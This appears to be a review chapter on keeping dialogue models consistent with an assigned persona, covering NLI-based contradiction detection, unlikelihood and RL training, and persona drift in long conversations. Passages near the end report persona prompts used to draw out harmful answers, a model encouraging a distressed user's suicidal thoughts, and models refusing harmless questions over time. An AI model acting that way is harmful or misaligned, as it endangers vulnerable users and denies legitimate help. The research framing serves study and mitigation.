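A model that learns to predict the next reply minimises the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | P, c, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where P is the persona, c is the conversation so far and the w's are the words of the reply a person really gave. Only the real reply appears in this formula. Raising the probability of its words takes probability away from all other words, but the loss doesn't treat a contradiction as worse than any other wrong answer. If the real reply was "I have a dog", then "I have a boat" and "I have no pets" are simply two things the person didn't write.

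Contradictions even have an advantage over unrelated replies, because they often share words with the persona. "I love running" has more words in common with "I do not like running" than a remark about the weather does. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) measured a transformer's perplexity on the reply "I love running" after two opposite statements. The perplexity was almost the same for both: 25.5 after a statement ending "I do not like running though" and 26.2 after one ending "I do like running though".

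On average, too, the model assigned higher probability to contradictory replies, with a perplexity of 12.5 against 36.7 for neutral ones. Given one of each, it selected the neutral reply only 18% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet its perplexity on ordinary persona conversations was 11.4, about as good as the best systems of the time.

Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, found the same weakness in three of the best persona-conditioned models then available, including TransferTransfo. Each model ranked 31 candidate replies to a conversation: the real one, ten that agreed with the persona, ten neutral ones and ten that contradicted it. The models ranked a contradictory reply first in 42% to 47% of the 542 test cases. This was worse than chance, since a random ranking would put a contradictory reply first in 32% of cases (10 out of 31). The ten replies that agreed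 with the persona came first in only 26% to 28% of cases.

Kim and colleagues then compared the perplexity of individual words. One persona included "I am a blonde girl with short hair". The word "blonde" in the real reply had a perplexity of 462, while "brown" in the contradictory reply "What color is your hair? Mine is brown" had a perplexity of 17. Across all the cases they examined, the contradicting words averaged 107, compared with 280 for the matching words in the real replies. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Kim and colleagues examined only contradictions that the model had ranked first, and it ranked them first because their words had low perplexity. "Mine is" after a question about hair colour also makes any colour easy to predict.

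All these models date from 2020 or earlier and are very small by current standards, so the rates are a poor guide to today's assistants. But the loss function hasn't changed, and a model trained only to imitate replies still has to learn indirectly that contradictions are mistakes.

### Labelling contradictions in PersonaChat

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Welleck and colleagues treated persona consistency as an NLI problem. They drew many labelled sentence pairs from PersonaChat without asking people to judge each pair.

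Crowdworkers first reduced each of 10,832 profile sentences to a triple of subject, relation and object. "I have a pet dog" became (I, have_pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to remarks by speakers with that profile sentence if the remark contained the object or closely resembled the sentence. Rules applied to the triples produced the labels:

| Sentence pair | Rule | Label |
|---|---|---|
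| "It helps me focus for my chess tournaments" / "I like to play chess" | same triple | entailment |
| "My vehicle is older model car" / "I have pets" | unrelated relations | neutral |
| "I really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" / "I like to cook" | opposite relations | contradiction |
| "Height is missing from my stature" / "I am 7 foot tall" | incompatible objects | contradiction |
| "A brother and 3 sisters" / "a brother and four sisters" | changed number | contradiction |

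The resulting dataset, Dialogue NLI, has 310,110 training pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels.

The rules are rough. For example, they count any two different professions as a contradiction, though some people have two jobs. Welleck and colleagues had three people label each of the 16,500 test pairs, and kept the 12,376 for which at least two of them agreed with the automatic label. The quarter that failed this check gives some idea of how noisy the training labels are.

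The better of the two classifiers was right on 92.5% of the confirmed sentence pairs. A classifier trained on an existing NLI dataset built from image captions was right on only 47%, so general-purpose contradiction detectors of the time weren't much use for small talk. Some labels can evidently be guessed from wording alone, since another classifier that saw only one sentence of each pair still scored 51.5%, against 35% for always giving the most common label.

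The method also assumes that every contradiction lies within a single pair of sentences. Suppose a profile includes "Sam is my only sibling" and "Sam is twelve", and the model mentions its brother's wife. Neither profile sentence rules that out by itself, so a classifier that checks them one at a time will probably miss the contradiction.

### Moving contradictory replies down the list

Welleck and colleagues used the classifier to re-rank the candidate replies of the key-value model from the original PersonaChat study. The classifier compares each candidate with every profile sentence. If it finds no contradiction, the candidate's contradiction score is 0. Otherwise the score is the classifier's confidence in the clearest contradiction it found. The candidate's new score is

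new sᵢ = sᵢ − λ(s₁ − sₖ) × contradiction scoreᵢ

where sᵢ is the dialogue model's original score for candidate i, s₁ is the score of its top candidate, and sₖ is the score of the candidate in k-th place. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the top candidate scores 0.90, the k-th scores 0.60, λ is 1, and the classifier is 80% confident that the top candidate contradicts the persona. Its new score is

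0.90 − 1 × (0.90 − 0.60) × 0.8 = 0.66

At full confidence it would drop to 0.60, level with the k-th candidate. Using the gap between s₁ and sₖ puts the penalty on the same scale as the model's scores. Welleck and colleagues set λ to 1 and k to 10.

They tested the method on three sets of conversations in which a contradiction was a likely mistake, covering what a character has, what it likes and its other attributes.

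| Top-ranked reply | Has | Likes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts persona, before | 32.5% | 17.6% | 8.0% |
| Contradicts persona, after | 9.0% | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| Entails persona, before | 55.2% | 77.9% | 87.5% |
| Entails persona, after | 74.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% |

Re-ranking also made the model pick the real reply slightly more often on all three sets. However, the test favours the classifier, because the same triples and rules produced both its training data and the contradictory candidates in the test.

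Human evaluation showed a smaller change. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each version of the model and marked every reply that contradicted the persona or something the model had said earlier. The share of contradictory replies fell from 23% to 19%. Adjusted for how strict each worker was, it fell from 25% to 16%, with uncertainties of 8 and 6 points. If those two estimates are independent, the drop of 9 points is about 0.9 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The result may be weaker partly because the classifier compared replies only with the persona, not with the model's earlier replies.

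### A simulated listener

Re-ranking requires thousands of labelled contradictions. Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that doesn't need them from research on how people choose words. Their model simulates a listener who has to pick out the model's own persona from a set that also includes two distractors from other conversations. It then raises the probability of words that help the listener guess correctly.

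The calculation uses only the dialogue model itself. For each possible next word, the listener's belief in persona i is

L(i) = p(word | i)^β × prior(i) / Σⱼ p(word | j)^β × prior(j)

where the sum runs over all three personas. The prior is the listener's belief after the previous word, and it starts out equal for all three. The exponent β controls how much a single word can change the listener's mind. The speaker then multiplies each word's ordinary probability by L(i)^α, where i is its own persona.

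Suppose the character is blonde and neither distractor is. After "my hair is", the model gives "brown" a probability of 0.06 and "blonde" 0.04, so it would normally choose the wrong word. With a distractor persona it would give "brown" 0.08 and "blonde" 0.01. If β is 1, the listener's belief in the right persona is

- 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.08 + 0.08) = 0.27 after "brown"
- 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.67 after "blonde".

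With α = 2, the scores become 0.06 × 0.27² ≈ 0.004 for "brown" and 0.04 × 0.67² ≈ 0.018 for "blonde". The model now favours "blonde" by about four to one. (These probabilities are illustrative.)

A distractor who is also blonde would not help with this word, so Kim and colleagues trained a memory network to choose useful distractors. The table shows how often a contradictory reply ranked first with this method, with NLI re-ranking, and with both.

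| Model | No remedy | Listener | NLI re-ranking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 46.3% | 24.5% | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| TransferTransfo | 46.5% | 19.7% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Blender | 42.4% | 19.6% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

The listener roughly halved the contradictions, while re-ranking removed about four-fifths or more. Re-ranking again had the advantage of a classifier trained on the kind of contradiction in the test.

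Human ratings support the listener more strongly than they support re-ranking. Three people each rated TransferTransfo's replies in 250 test conversations as consistent (1), neutral (0) or contradictory (−1). Adding the listener raised the average rating from 0.53 to 0.61, a gain of nearly three standard errors, and the replies were no less engaging. The method can also make a model more consistent with its own earlier replies. When Kim and colleagues replaced the persona with Blender's previous remarks, the share of cases in which Blender ranked a contradictory reply first fell from 42.4% to 26.4%.

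If α is too high, the model selects words almost entirely for how well they identify its persona. Given a persona that loves cats and enjoys building houses, the model wrote "i build houses for my cats" with α at 8 and "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets" with α at 10.

### Penalising contradictions in training

The remedies so far leave the dialogue model as it is and correct its choices afterwards. Li and colleagues changed the training loss. Their unlikelihood training keeps the usual loss for acceptable replies and adds a term for contradictory ones:

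L(unlikelihood) = −Σₜ log(1 − p(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁))

Here the w's are the words of a contradictory reply and x is the text before it. If the model gives one of those words a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, compared with about 0.1 for a word with a probability of 0.1. Training therefore pushes hardest against the contradictions the model is most likely to produce. The formula penalises every word of the reply, including harmless ones such as "I" and "have", so the ordinary loss has to keep those words probable elsewhere.

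The contradictory replies came from Dialogue NLI. Training raised their average perplexity from 12.5 to 248.9, but that of neutral replies only from 36.7 to 39.4. The model chose a neutral reply over a contradictory one 78% of the time, up from 18%. In the running example, the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 after "I do not like running though" and fell from 26.2 to 3.1 after "I do like running though", so the model had learned to take account of the "not".

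The effects were smaller when the model was given a whole conversation. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model ranked the neutral reply higher 69.8% of the time, up from 36.8%. Perplexity on ordinary conversations rose only from 11.4 to 11.8. All these figures describe how the model scored sentences that Li and colleagues supplied. Li and colleagues had people judge their experiments on repetition and vocabulary, but did not report having people judge contradictions in the model's own replies.

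Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, did score replies that their model wrote itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward combined two parts:

R = 0.4 × naturalness + 0.6 × (highest entailment − highest contradiction)

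The naturalness score came from a classifier used to distinguish the model's replies from human ones. The other part came from a natural language inference (NLI) classifier that compared the reply with each profile sentence. This part was close to 0.6 for a reply that clearly restated a profile sentence, about 0 for a neutral reply, and close to −0.6 for a clear contradiction.

A different NLI classifier labelled 19.1% of the new model's replies as entailing the persona and 5.6% as contradicting it. Among six other systems, the highest entailment rate was 14.6% and the lowest contradiction rate was 9.0%. In one example, the persona was a 12-year-old girl and the user said they were 24. One of the other systems answered "I am 32 and older than you", while the new model said it was 12.

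The naturalness score was essential. With the NLI reward alone, contradictions fell from 12.1% to 7.2%, but perplexity rose from 34.5 to 41.3 and the replies became much less varied. Adding the naturalness score reduced contradictions further and lowered perplexity to 29.9. Without it, the model had probably learned to repeat a few safe phrases from the profile because the classifier scored them highly, and the naturalness score prevented this.

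Song and colleagues also asked people to judge consistency, but the results were not statistically significant because most of the sampled replies had nothing to do with the persona. They instead had people check the classifier's labels and found reasonably good agreement. The reward classifier and the evaluation classifier were both trained on Dialogue NLI, so they probably make some of the same mistakes.

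### The order of the profile sentences

Reordering the sentences in a profile doesn't change its meaning, but it can change a model's reply. In *Towards Robust Personalized Dialogue Generation via Order-Insensitive Representation Regularization*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT2 and BART on PersonaChat and tried every order of the profile for each test conversation. They used BLEU to compare the models' replies with the real ones. Between the best and worst orders, BLEU fell by 29.4% for GPT2 (from 16.79 to 11.85) and by 83.2% for BART (from 28.17 to 4.73).

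Those figures overstate what a developer would see. Five sentences have 120 possible orders, and Chen and colleagues picked the best and worst separately for each conversation, after comparing the replies with the real one. Their models also chose words partly at random, so the best of 120 attempts would beat the worst even if the order never changed. When they randomly shuffled every profile and scored the whole test set 100 times, the standard deviation of the average score was only about 0.04 BLEU points for GPT2 and 0.1 for BART. Sentence order may still give an individual user a bad reply, but it has little influence on average quality.

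Their fix shows the model each profile in two orders during training and penalises any difference between its predictions:

L = −log p(r | c, P) + γ · D[p(r | c, P), p(r | c, P′)]

P′ is the shuffled profile, D measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are, and γ is the weight of the penalty. The gap between the best and worst profile orders shrank from about 5 BLEU points to 0.7 for GPT2, but was still over 20 points for BART. Human judges thought GPT2's replies became more fluent and fitted the conversation better, but their average rating for persona consistency stayed at 1.719 out of 2.

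### More personas and better use of them

Another way to reduce contradictions is to train on far more examples of people talking in line with their own profiles. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue Language Model with Large-Scale Persona Data Engineering*, used Dialogue NLI to train a program that extracts the personal fact in a remark as a triple. They ran it on 5.6 billion Reddit comments, filtered the results to 470 million remarks with 36 million personas, and pretrained a dialogue model called PPDS on this data.

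Because every persona in this kind of data comes from the replies themselves, the replies always seem to mention it, and a model learns to bring up its persona whether or not anyone has asked. Hong and colleagues countered this by adding unrelated facts from other people's profiles, so the model had to work out which facts suited the conversation.

They tested several versions on PersonaChat. An NLI classifier sorted the replies, and people rated consistency from −1 (contradictory) to 1 (consistent and related to the persona). The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, gives contradictions as a share of the replies that touched on the persona.

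| Version | Entails persona | Contradicts persona | Contradictions among relevant replies | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained without personas | 11.6% | 5.3% | 31% | 0.02 |
| Pretrained with personas | 33.8% | 7.4% | 18% | 0.14 |
| With unrelated facts added | 42.7% | 5.8% | 12% | 0.42 |
| Then trained on PersonaChat | 39.1% | 4.1% | 9% | 0.44 |

The model pretrained without personas contradicted its profile slightly less often than the one pretrained with personas and unrelated facts (5.3% against 5.8%). However, 83% of its replies had nothing to do with the persona, and nearly a third of the rest contradicted it. Human ratings reflect the difference between the two models much better than the contradiction rate, which on its own would favour the model pretrained without personas.

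Saggar and colleagues created lower-quality replies for their scored training data by replacing one noun at a time in real replies, reasoning that nouns carry most of the facts in a persona. Changing "China" in "My father lives in China" could produce a contradiction, but many replacements were harmless paraphrases. They therefore scored each altered reply by how close its meaning was to the original, rather than labelling every one as wrong. Four people rated 100 replies from 1 to 3, and consistency with the persona rose from 2.58 to 2.86. Relevance to the conversation also rose, from 2.35 to 2.61, so the model hadn't become more consistent by changing the subject.

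*MoCoRP* (Lee, Choi and Lee, 2025) starts by running an NLI classifier over pairs of profile sentences and replies in the ConvAI2 training data. The classifier labelled 84% of the pairs neutral, 14% entailment and under 2% contradiction. Most profile sentences are therefore irrelevant to most replies, and the data has no labels showing which ones are relevant.

In MoCoRP, before writing a reply, the model predicts how it will relate to each profile sentence (entailment, neutral or contradiction). The model converts these predictions into a vector, which it adds to the starting point of the reply. It learns to make the predictions during training by matching the labels of an NLI classifier that is given the real reply. If the user asks about holidays, the model can select the profile sentence about volunteering at a soup kitchen before it starts writing.

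The gains were modest. On ConvAI2, the C score (entailments minus contradictions) rose from 15.04 for plain BART to about 16. The same classifier supplied the training labels and calculated the C score, which may have inflated the gain. Hits@1 rose from 90.5% to 90.7%.

Lee and colleagues used a two-step version for large language models. One copy of the model drafts a reply, the classifier labels the draft against each profile sentence, and a second copy uses the labels to write the final reply. The C score rose from 17.35 to 17.78 for Llama 3 and from 18.57 to 18.62 for Mistral, but fell from 21.20 to 20.70 for a small Qwen2 model. Simply training the models to prefer the real reply to a random one raised the score more, by about 0.9 for Llama 3 and 1.2 for Mistral. All three models were old when the study appeared, but the pattern suggests that explicit contradiction labels add little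 once a model is good at language.

### What a contradiction score misses

The C score catches a model that ignores its persona, but it is biased towards replies that mention the profile, so it can favour ones that ignore the conversation. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the user says "I am an alcoholic who is recovering", and the human reply congratulates him. The model with the simulated listener, given a persona who had spent 15 years at one company, answered "i work in a company and i'm a workaholic". This fits the persona but would be a hurtful thing to say. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the user is sympathising with a librarian about her salary after she has already mentioned her trips to Spain. TransferTransfo responds that it has been to Spain and likes it.

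Song and colleagues' classifier labelled about half of the human replies in PersonaChat as neutral towards the persona, even though the speakers had been told to play a character. A model therefore shouldn't try to entail a profile sentence with every reply. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well replies used the persona, MoCoRP scored 0.49 and the human replies 0.46. The measure probably favours replies that mention the profile, since the model is unlikely to have been better than people at playing a person.

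*SimOAP* (2023) describes a method that checks replies for both relevance to the conversation and consistency with the persona. It generates many candidate replies, discards those that don't fit the conversation, and then uses an NLI classifier to choose among the rest. This order helps because the first step discards off-topic replies, such as one about Spain in a conversation about a librarian's pay, before the classifier can choose them.

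Classifier errors matter more as contradictions become rarer. Suppose 2% of a model's replies contradict the persona, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the acceptable replies. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 180 real contradictions and 196 false ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. A further drop in the measured rate may then only mean that the model has learned to avoid acceptable replies that the classifier wrongly flags. C scores from different papers also aren't comparable. TransferTransfo's is 0.86 in Kim and colleagues' tests and 12.59 in Lee and colleagues'.

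Comparing sentences misses some inconsistencies. *PICon* (2026), which tests personas by interrogation, notes that NLI classifiers and language-model judges look only for conflicts within what a character has said. A character who claims to have grown up by the sea in Paris contradicts no profile sentence, but the claim is false. These judges also don't check whether a character answers a repeated question the same way. Most tests ask unconnected questions, so they rarely lead a character to reveal that two of its earlier answers can't both be true.

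A character's behaviour can also conflict with its self-description. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, tested personas that a model had inferred from short chats with real users. Each persona filled in a personality questionnaire, chose between courses of action in set scenarios, and answered open-ended questions. The consistency score is the correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour across six personality traits. A persona that rates itself as highly organised and then keeps choosing the disorganised option would score badly, even if none of its sentences contradicted each other. Personas built from an enriched profile matched their own questionnaires more closely than those built from the raw chat.

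## How long a persona lasts in a conversation

A typical PersonaChat conversation had about 15 messages, so a model had little time to slip out of character. Conversations can now be far longer. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, includes a session of 1,242 turns in which the model took 9,643 steps. A tutor or companion chatbot has to stay in character for as long as the user keeps talking.

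Persona drift is a model's gradual departure from its assigned persona as a conversation goes on. For example, a model told to play a vampire may slide back into the polite assistant its developer trained. Researchers also use the term when an assistant with no assigned persona slides away from its default character into something stranger, or when a model takes on the manner of whoever it is talking to. These kinds of drift need different remedies, and a remedy for one could make another worse.

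### Asking the same questions again

Contradiction detectors compare individual sentences, so they can miss a slow change of mood or attitude. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask a model a fixed set of questions about its persona before the conversation starts, then ask the same questions again at later turns. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Drift at turn t is

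drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

where A₀ is the first answer, Aₜ is the answer at turn t and E is the embedding model. Suppose a model playing an anxious student first says that she is dreading her exams. If it later says the same thing in other words, the cosine might be 0.95 and the drift 0.05. If it says that she feels calm and well prepared, the cosine might be 0.70 and the drift 0.30. (These values are illustrative.)

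The score measures how far an answer has moved but not in which direction, and using it assumes that the first answer suited the persona. A direct question can also cue the model to answer in character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite earlier experiments in which models kept answering such questions in character while the persona faded from their ordinary conversation. Some researchers therefore rate the ordinary replies too, or rate only those.

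### Drift within eight rounds

Luo and Laban adapted their method from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In that study, two copies of a chatbot with different system prompts talked to each other for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the message to one copy with a test question, and had that copy answer again. They scored the answers with simple programs, such as a language detector for the prompt "Always reply in French".

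In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each copy followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could pick up only from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are long out of date, but later work still relies on Li and colleagues' explanation for the drift.

When a transformer produces a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. Let π be the share of attention on the system prompt. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, π stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply but dropped sharply after each message from the other speaker. The growing amount of text alone doesn't explain this pattern, because it would have made π fall steadily with every word. Li and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, the vectors for the model's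 own words stay within the range of directions set by the text it started from. Another speaker's words widen that range, which could explain the drops.

These measurements show only that attention to the prompt and obedience to it fell together. To test the idea further, Li and colleagues raised attention to the prompt directly, with a method called split-softmax:

π′ = πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1

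If the system prompt gets 4% of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to 20%, and everything else falls from 96% to 80%. Split-softmax reduced drift, which supports the explanation. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages reduced drift more than split-softmax in the later rounds, but it took up much of the model's context window. The more strongly Li and colleagues applied either method, the lower the model scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

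### What is left after a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the real chats in a large public collection. The models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, and others consisted of ordinary requests, such as planning a trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points and gave the model the same tests at each one. They also ran every model without a persona to see what the models were drifting toward.

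The models gradually lost their assigned characters in both kinds of dialogue, usually faster when the user had tasks to complete. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same model gave without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished the model with a persona from the model without one fell by 41% between the start and the end. The models were therefore reverting to the default assistant, even though the persona was still in their context window, which was comfortably long enough for the longest dialogue. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

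Reversion improved the models in some ways. At the start, models with a persona followed instructions less well than the same models without one and were more likely to comply with harmful requests. Both gaps narrowed as the character faded, although the persona models mostly still did worse on a stricter test of instruction following. However, in the interviews, the models refused harmless questions more often as time went on. Gemma 3, playing a character called Mary Sibley, at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a TV show but refused it after 102 rounds.

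A fix that kept the persona intact for 100 rounds would probably also keep these drawbacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the persona is for. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor persona that is supposed to teach by asking questions. If it reverts to the default assistant and starts explaining everything, its answers may all be correct, but the student no longer has to work them out.

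### Drifting away from the assistant

The default assistant is also a character, and a model can stop playing it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis*, using the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its average internal activity while it answered questions in each role. They subtracted the average across all roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default character.

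Other AI models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that moved them away included emotional disclosures, demands to describe what being an AI feels like, and requests to write in a particular voice. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept them close to the persona.

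The model's position depended mainly on what the user had just said, although that in turn depended on how the conversation had gone. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This movement therefore doesn't look like the slow loss of attention that Li and colleagues described. A change of subject could also reverse the movement. In one example, Qwen was playing a broker who helps people with insider trading. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the assistant's usual range, and it then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs.

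Moving away from the assistant persona increases the risk of harmful replies but doesn't always cause them. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52).

Lu and colleagues limit the movement with a method called activation capping:

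h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3 and the formula adds 3v, which brings the position back to 5 when v has length 1.

The researchers tested capping in Qwen and Llama on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful answers. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Without the cap, the prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a substantial share still succeeded with it. The researchers chose the best settings using these same tests, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is.

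There is much less evidence that capping works over a long conversation, only a few case studies. In one, Llama told a simulated user in distress that their relationship was special and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the cap on, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. None of the three models was a leading one, and none used step-by-step reasoning.

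Capping helps a model keep its default assistant persona, but it might weaken a persona that a developer has chosen on purpose. Lu and colleagues found that models adopted assigned roles more fully when pushed slightly away from the assistant, and the cap pushes the other way. With the cap on, Qwen still accepted the broker role while refusing or redirecting the unethical requests, but the researchers did not measure how well a capped model keeps an ordinary character.

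### Drifting towards the other speaker

When two models talk, each can pull the other away from its usual behaviour. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into that model's characteristic style, whatever the topic. The same happened when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, they tended to move towards each other's styles, but unequally. Claude Haiku changed little and strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easy to influence.

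In simulations, a model may even take over its partner's role, as when an adviser starts talking as if it were the client. Luo and Laban call this echoing and suspect that it happens partly because of how software labels the conversation. Chat models expect messages from a "user" and an "assistant", but when two models talk, every message is one model's output and the other's input. Their remedy is to store each message under its speaker's name and, before a model writes, relabel the whole history as "self" and "partner" from that model's point of view.

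Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with ordinary labels, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the new labels. The new labels also reduced drift, but the effect was much smaller. In conversations of up to 20 messages, drift in the answers about the character's worries and emotions fell by 0.02 to 0.04 on the cosine measure. Relabelling requires no training and adds almost no text. But it is designed for models that talk to each other, and a chatbot with a human user already has a natural "user" and "assistant".

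### When the persona drops out of the prompt

Some apparent drift is a software fault. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic status checks, the agent began to refer to Paul as somebody else and said it couldn't message its user on Discord, where they were talking.

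The first theory was that the repetitive checks had gradually pushed the persona out. But the failure did not recur in 46 attempts to reproduce it with the persona in the system prompt, including an exact replay of the incident. The software had included the persona only when a session started, so when a session resumed, the model received the whole conversation history but no description of Paul.

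Fraile Navarro then varied whether the persona stayed in the system prompt. The agent failed in none of 20 sessions when the persona was there at every turn, and in 37 of 40 when it was there only at the start. The number of status checks, from one to 15, made little difference to how often the agent failed. The conversation history alone could sometimes maintain the persona. After a human exchange full of references to Paul, the agent did not disown the identity in any of 20 sessions. Putting the description back restored Paul in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it, including five in which the agent had just been treating Paul as somebody else.

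An agent could also sound as if it had recovered when it had not. In some failed sessions, the agent resumed normal conversation after the user corrected it. Fraile Navarro then asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 such agents answered as Paul, and most of the rest said they were Claude. All 17 agents whose persona had stayed in the prompt answered as Paul.

These experiments involved one persona and one model, but together with the 100-round dialogues they suggest that a model may keep its assigned name long after it has stopped behaving like the character. The model kept Paul's identity when the persona was in the prompt. The persona also stayed in the prompt in the 100-round dialogues, but the characters' style, knowledge and personality faded. Supplying the description at every turn is easy and clearly necessary, but it doesn't prevent gradual drift.

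### What to put in a reminder, and when

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The study included 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four AI judges that weren't shown the persona rated the latest messages on 18 ADHD symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

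The reminder was either a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona, the full persona again, or a correction written at that point in the conversation. Another model wrote the correction by comparing the latest symptom ratings with those at turn 4 and describing what the student should show more or less of. Fixed reminders came after turns 8, 16 and 24, while adaptive ones came whenever the total rating had moved far enough from its starting value. The model could see each reminder for only one reply.

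| Reminder | Timing | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without reminders, nearly three-quarters of the symptoms disappeared within 28 turns, so the problem persists in 2026 models. Some of the drop may be due to the student moving on to subjects where her symptoms don't come up. However, that would affect all the conditions, and the differences between them were large.

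Adaptive timing had no overall advantage over the fixed schedule. It typically sent the two-sentence reminder five times and the full persona four times, while the fixed schedule sent each three times. Content mattered more than timing. The full persona did somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, and the specific correction did much better than both.

The 87% describes only the decline after turn 8, when reminders could first take effect. Conversations without reminders had already lost about 8 of the eventual 20 points by then. The study also based its corrections on the same symptom ratings it used to measure success, so the model was in effect told what the judges would look for. Basing the corrections on one set of traits and measuring success on another would be a fairer test.

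The effect of a single reminder was also brief. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points over a four-turn stretch without a reminder. Over a stretch with one, they fell by 0.6 points for the short version and rose by 0.8 for the full persona. The stretches without reminders include the steep early decline, which exaggerates the contrast. Leins and colleagues also tried five fixed reminders instead of three, which helped only slightly. They did not measure whether reminders made the models less helpful. The most effective version requires regular ratings and an extra model to write the corrections, so it suits a research simulation better than a cheap chatbot.

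### Training a persona to last

Fine-tuning can build a character into the model itself. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three large models on transcripts of real court hearings and council meetings, then had them simulate the participants. They compared these with the same models without fine-tuning, prompted with detailed descriptions of the speakers and examples of their remarks. A classifier based on each speaker's real style rated 53% to 61% of the fine-tuned models' lines as plausible, compared with 26% to 38% for the prompted models.

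The fine-tuned characters were more convincing but no steadier. Between the first and last tenth of a meeting, their acceptance rates changed by 14, 4 and 9 percentage points in the three models, compared with 2, 4 and 7 points for the prompted versions. This comparison may favour prompting, because the models were given only about the last 750 words of the meeting, so a long history could not weaken the persona's influence. Fine-tuning also requires many transcripts of the person, and it made speakers more responsive to one another in Qwen but less so in LLaMA.

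Another approach is to reward consistency directly. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model played a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner. A larger model checked each line against the persona, and training made the Llama model more likely to produce lines that passed. The patient was the hardest role. Models playing someone with depression tended to act as if cured after a few kind words, perhaps because their original training had made them cheerful and agreeable. The table shows the share of the patient's lines that fitted the persona, by conversation length.

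| Training | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines | 60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 68% | 64% | 57% |
| Imitating example dialogues | 67% | 57% | 47% | 52% |
| Rewarding consistency | 95% | 90% | 88% | 88% |

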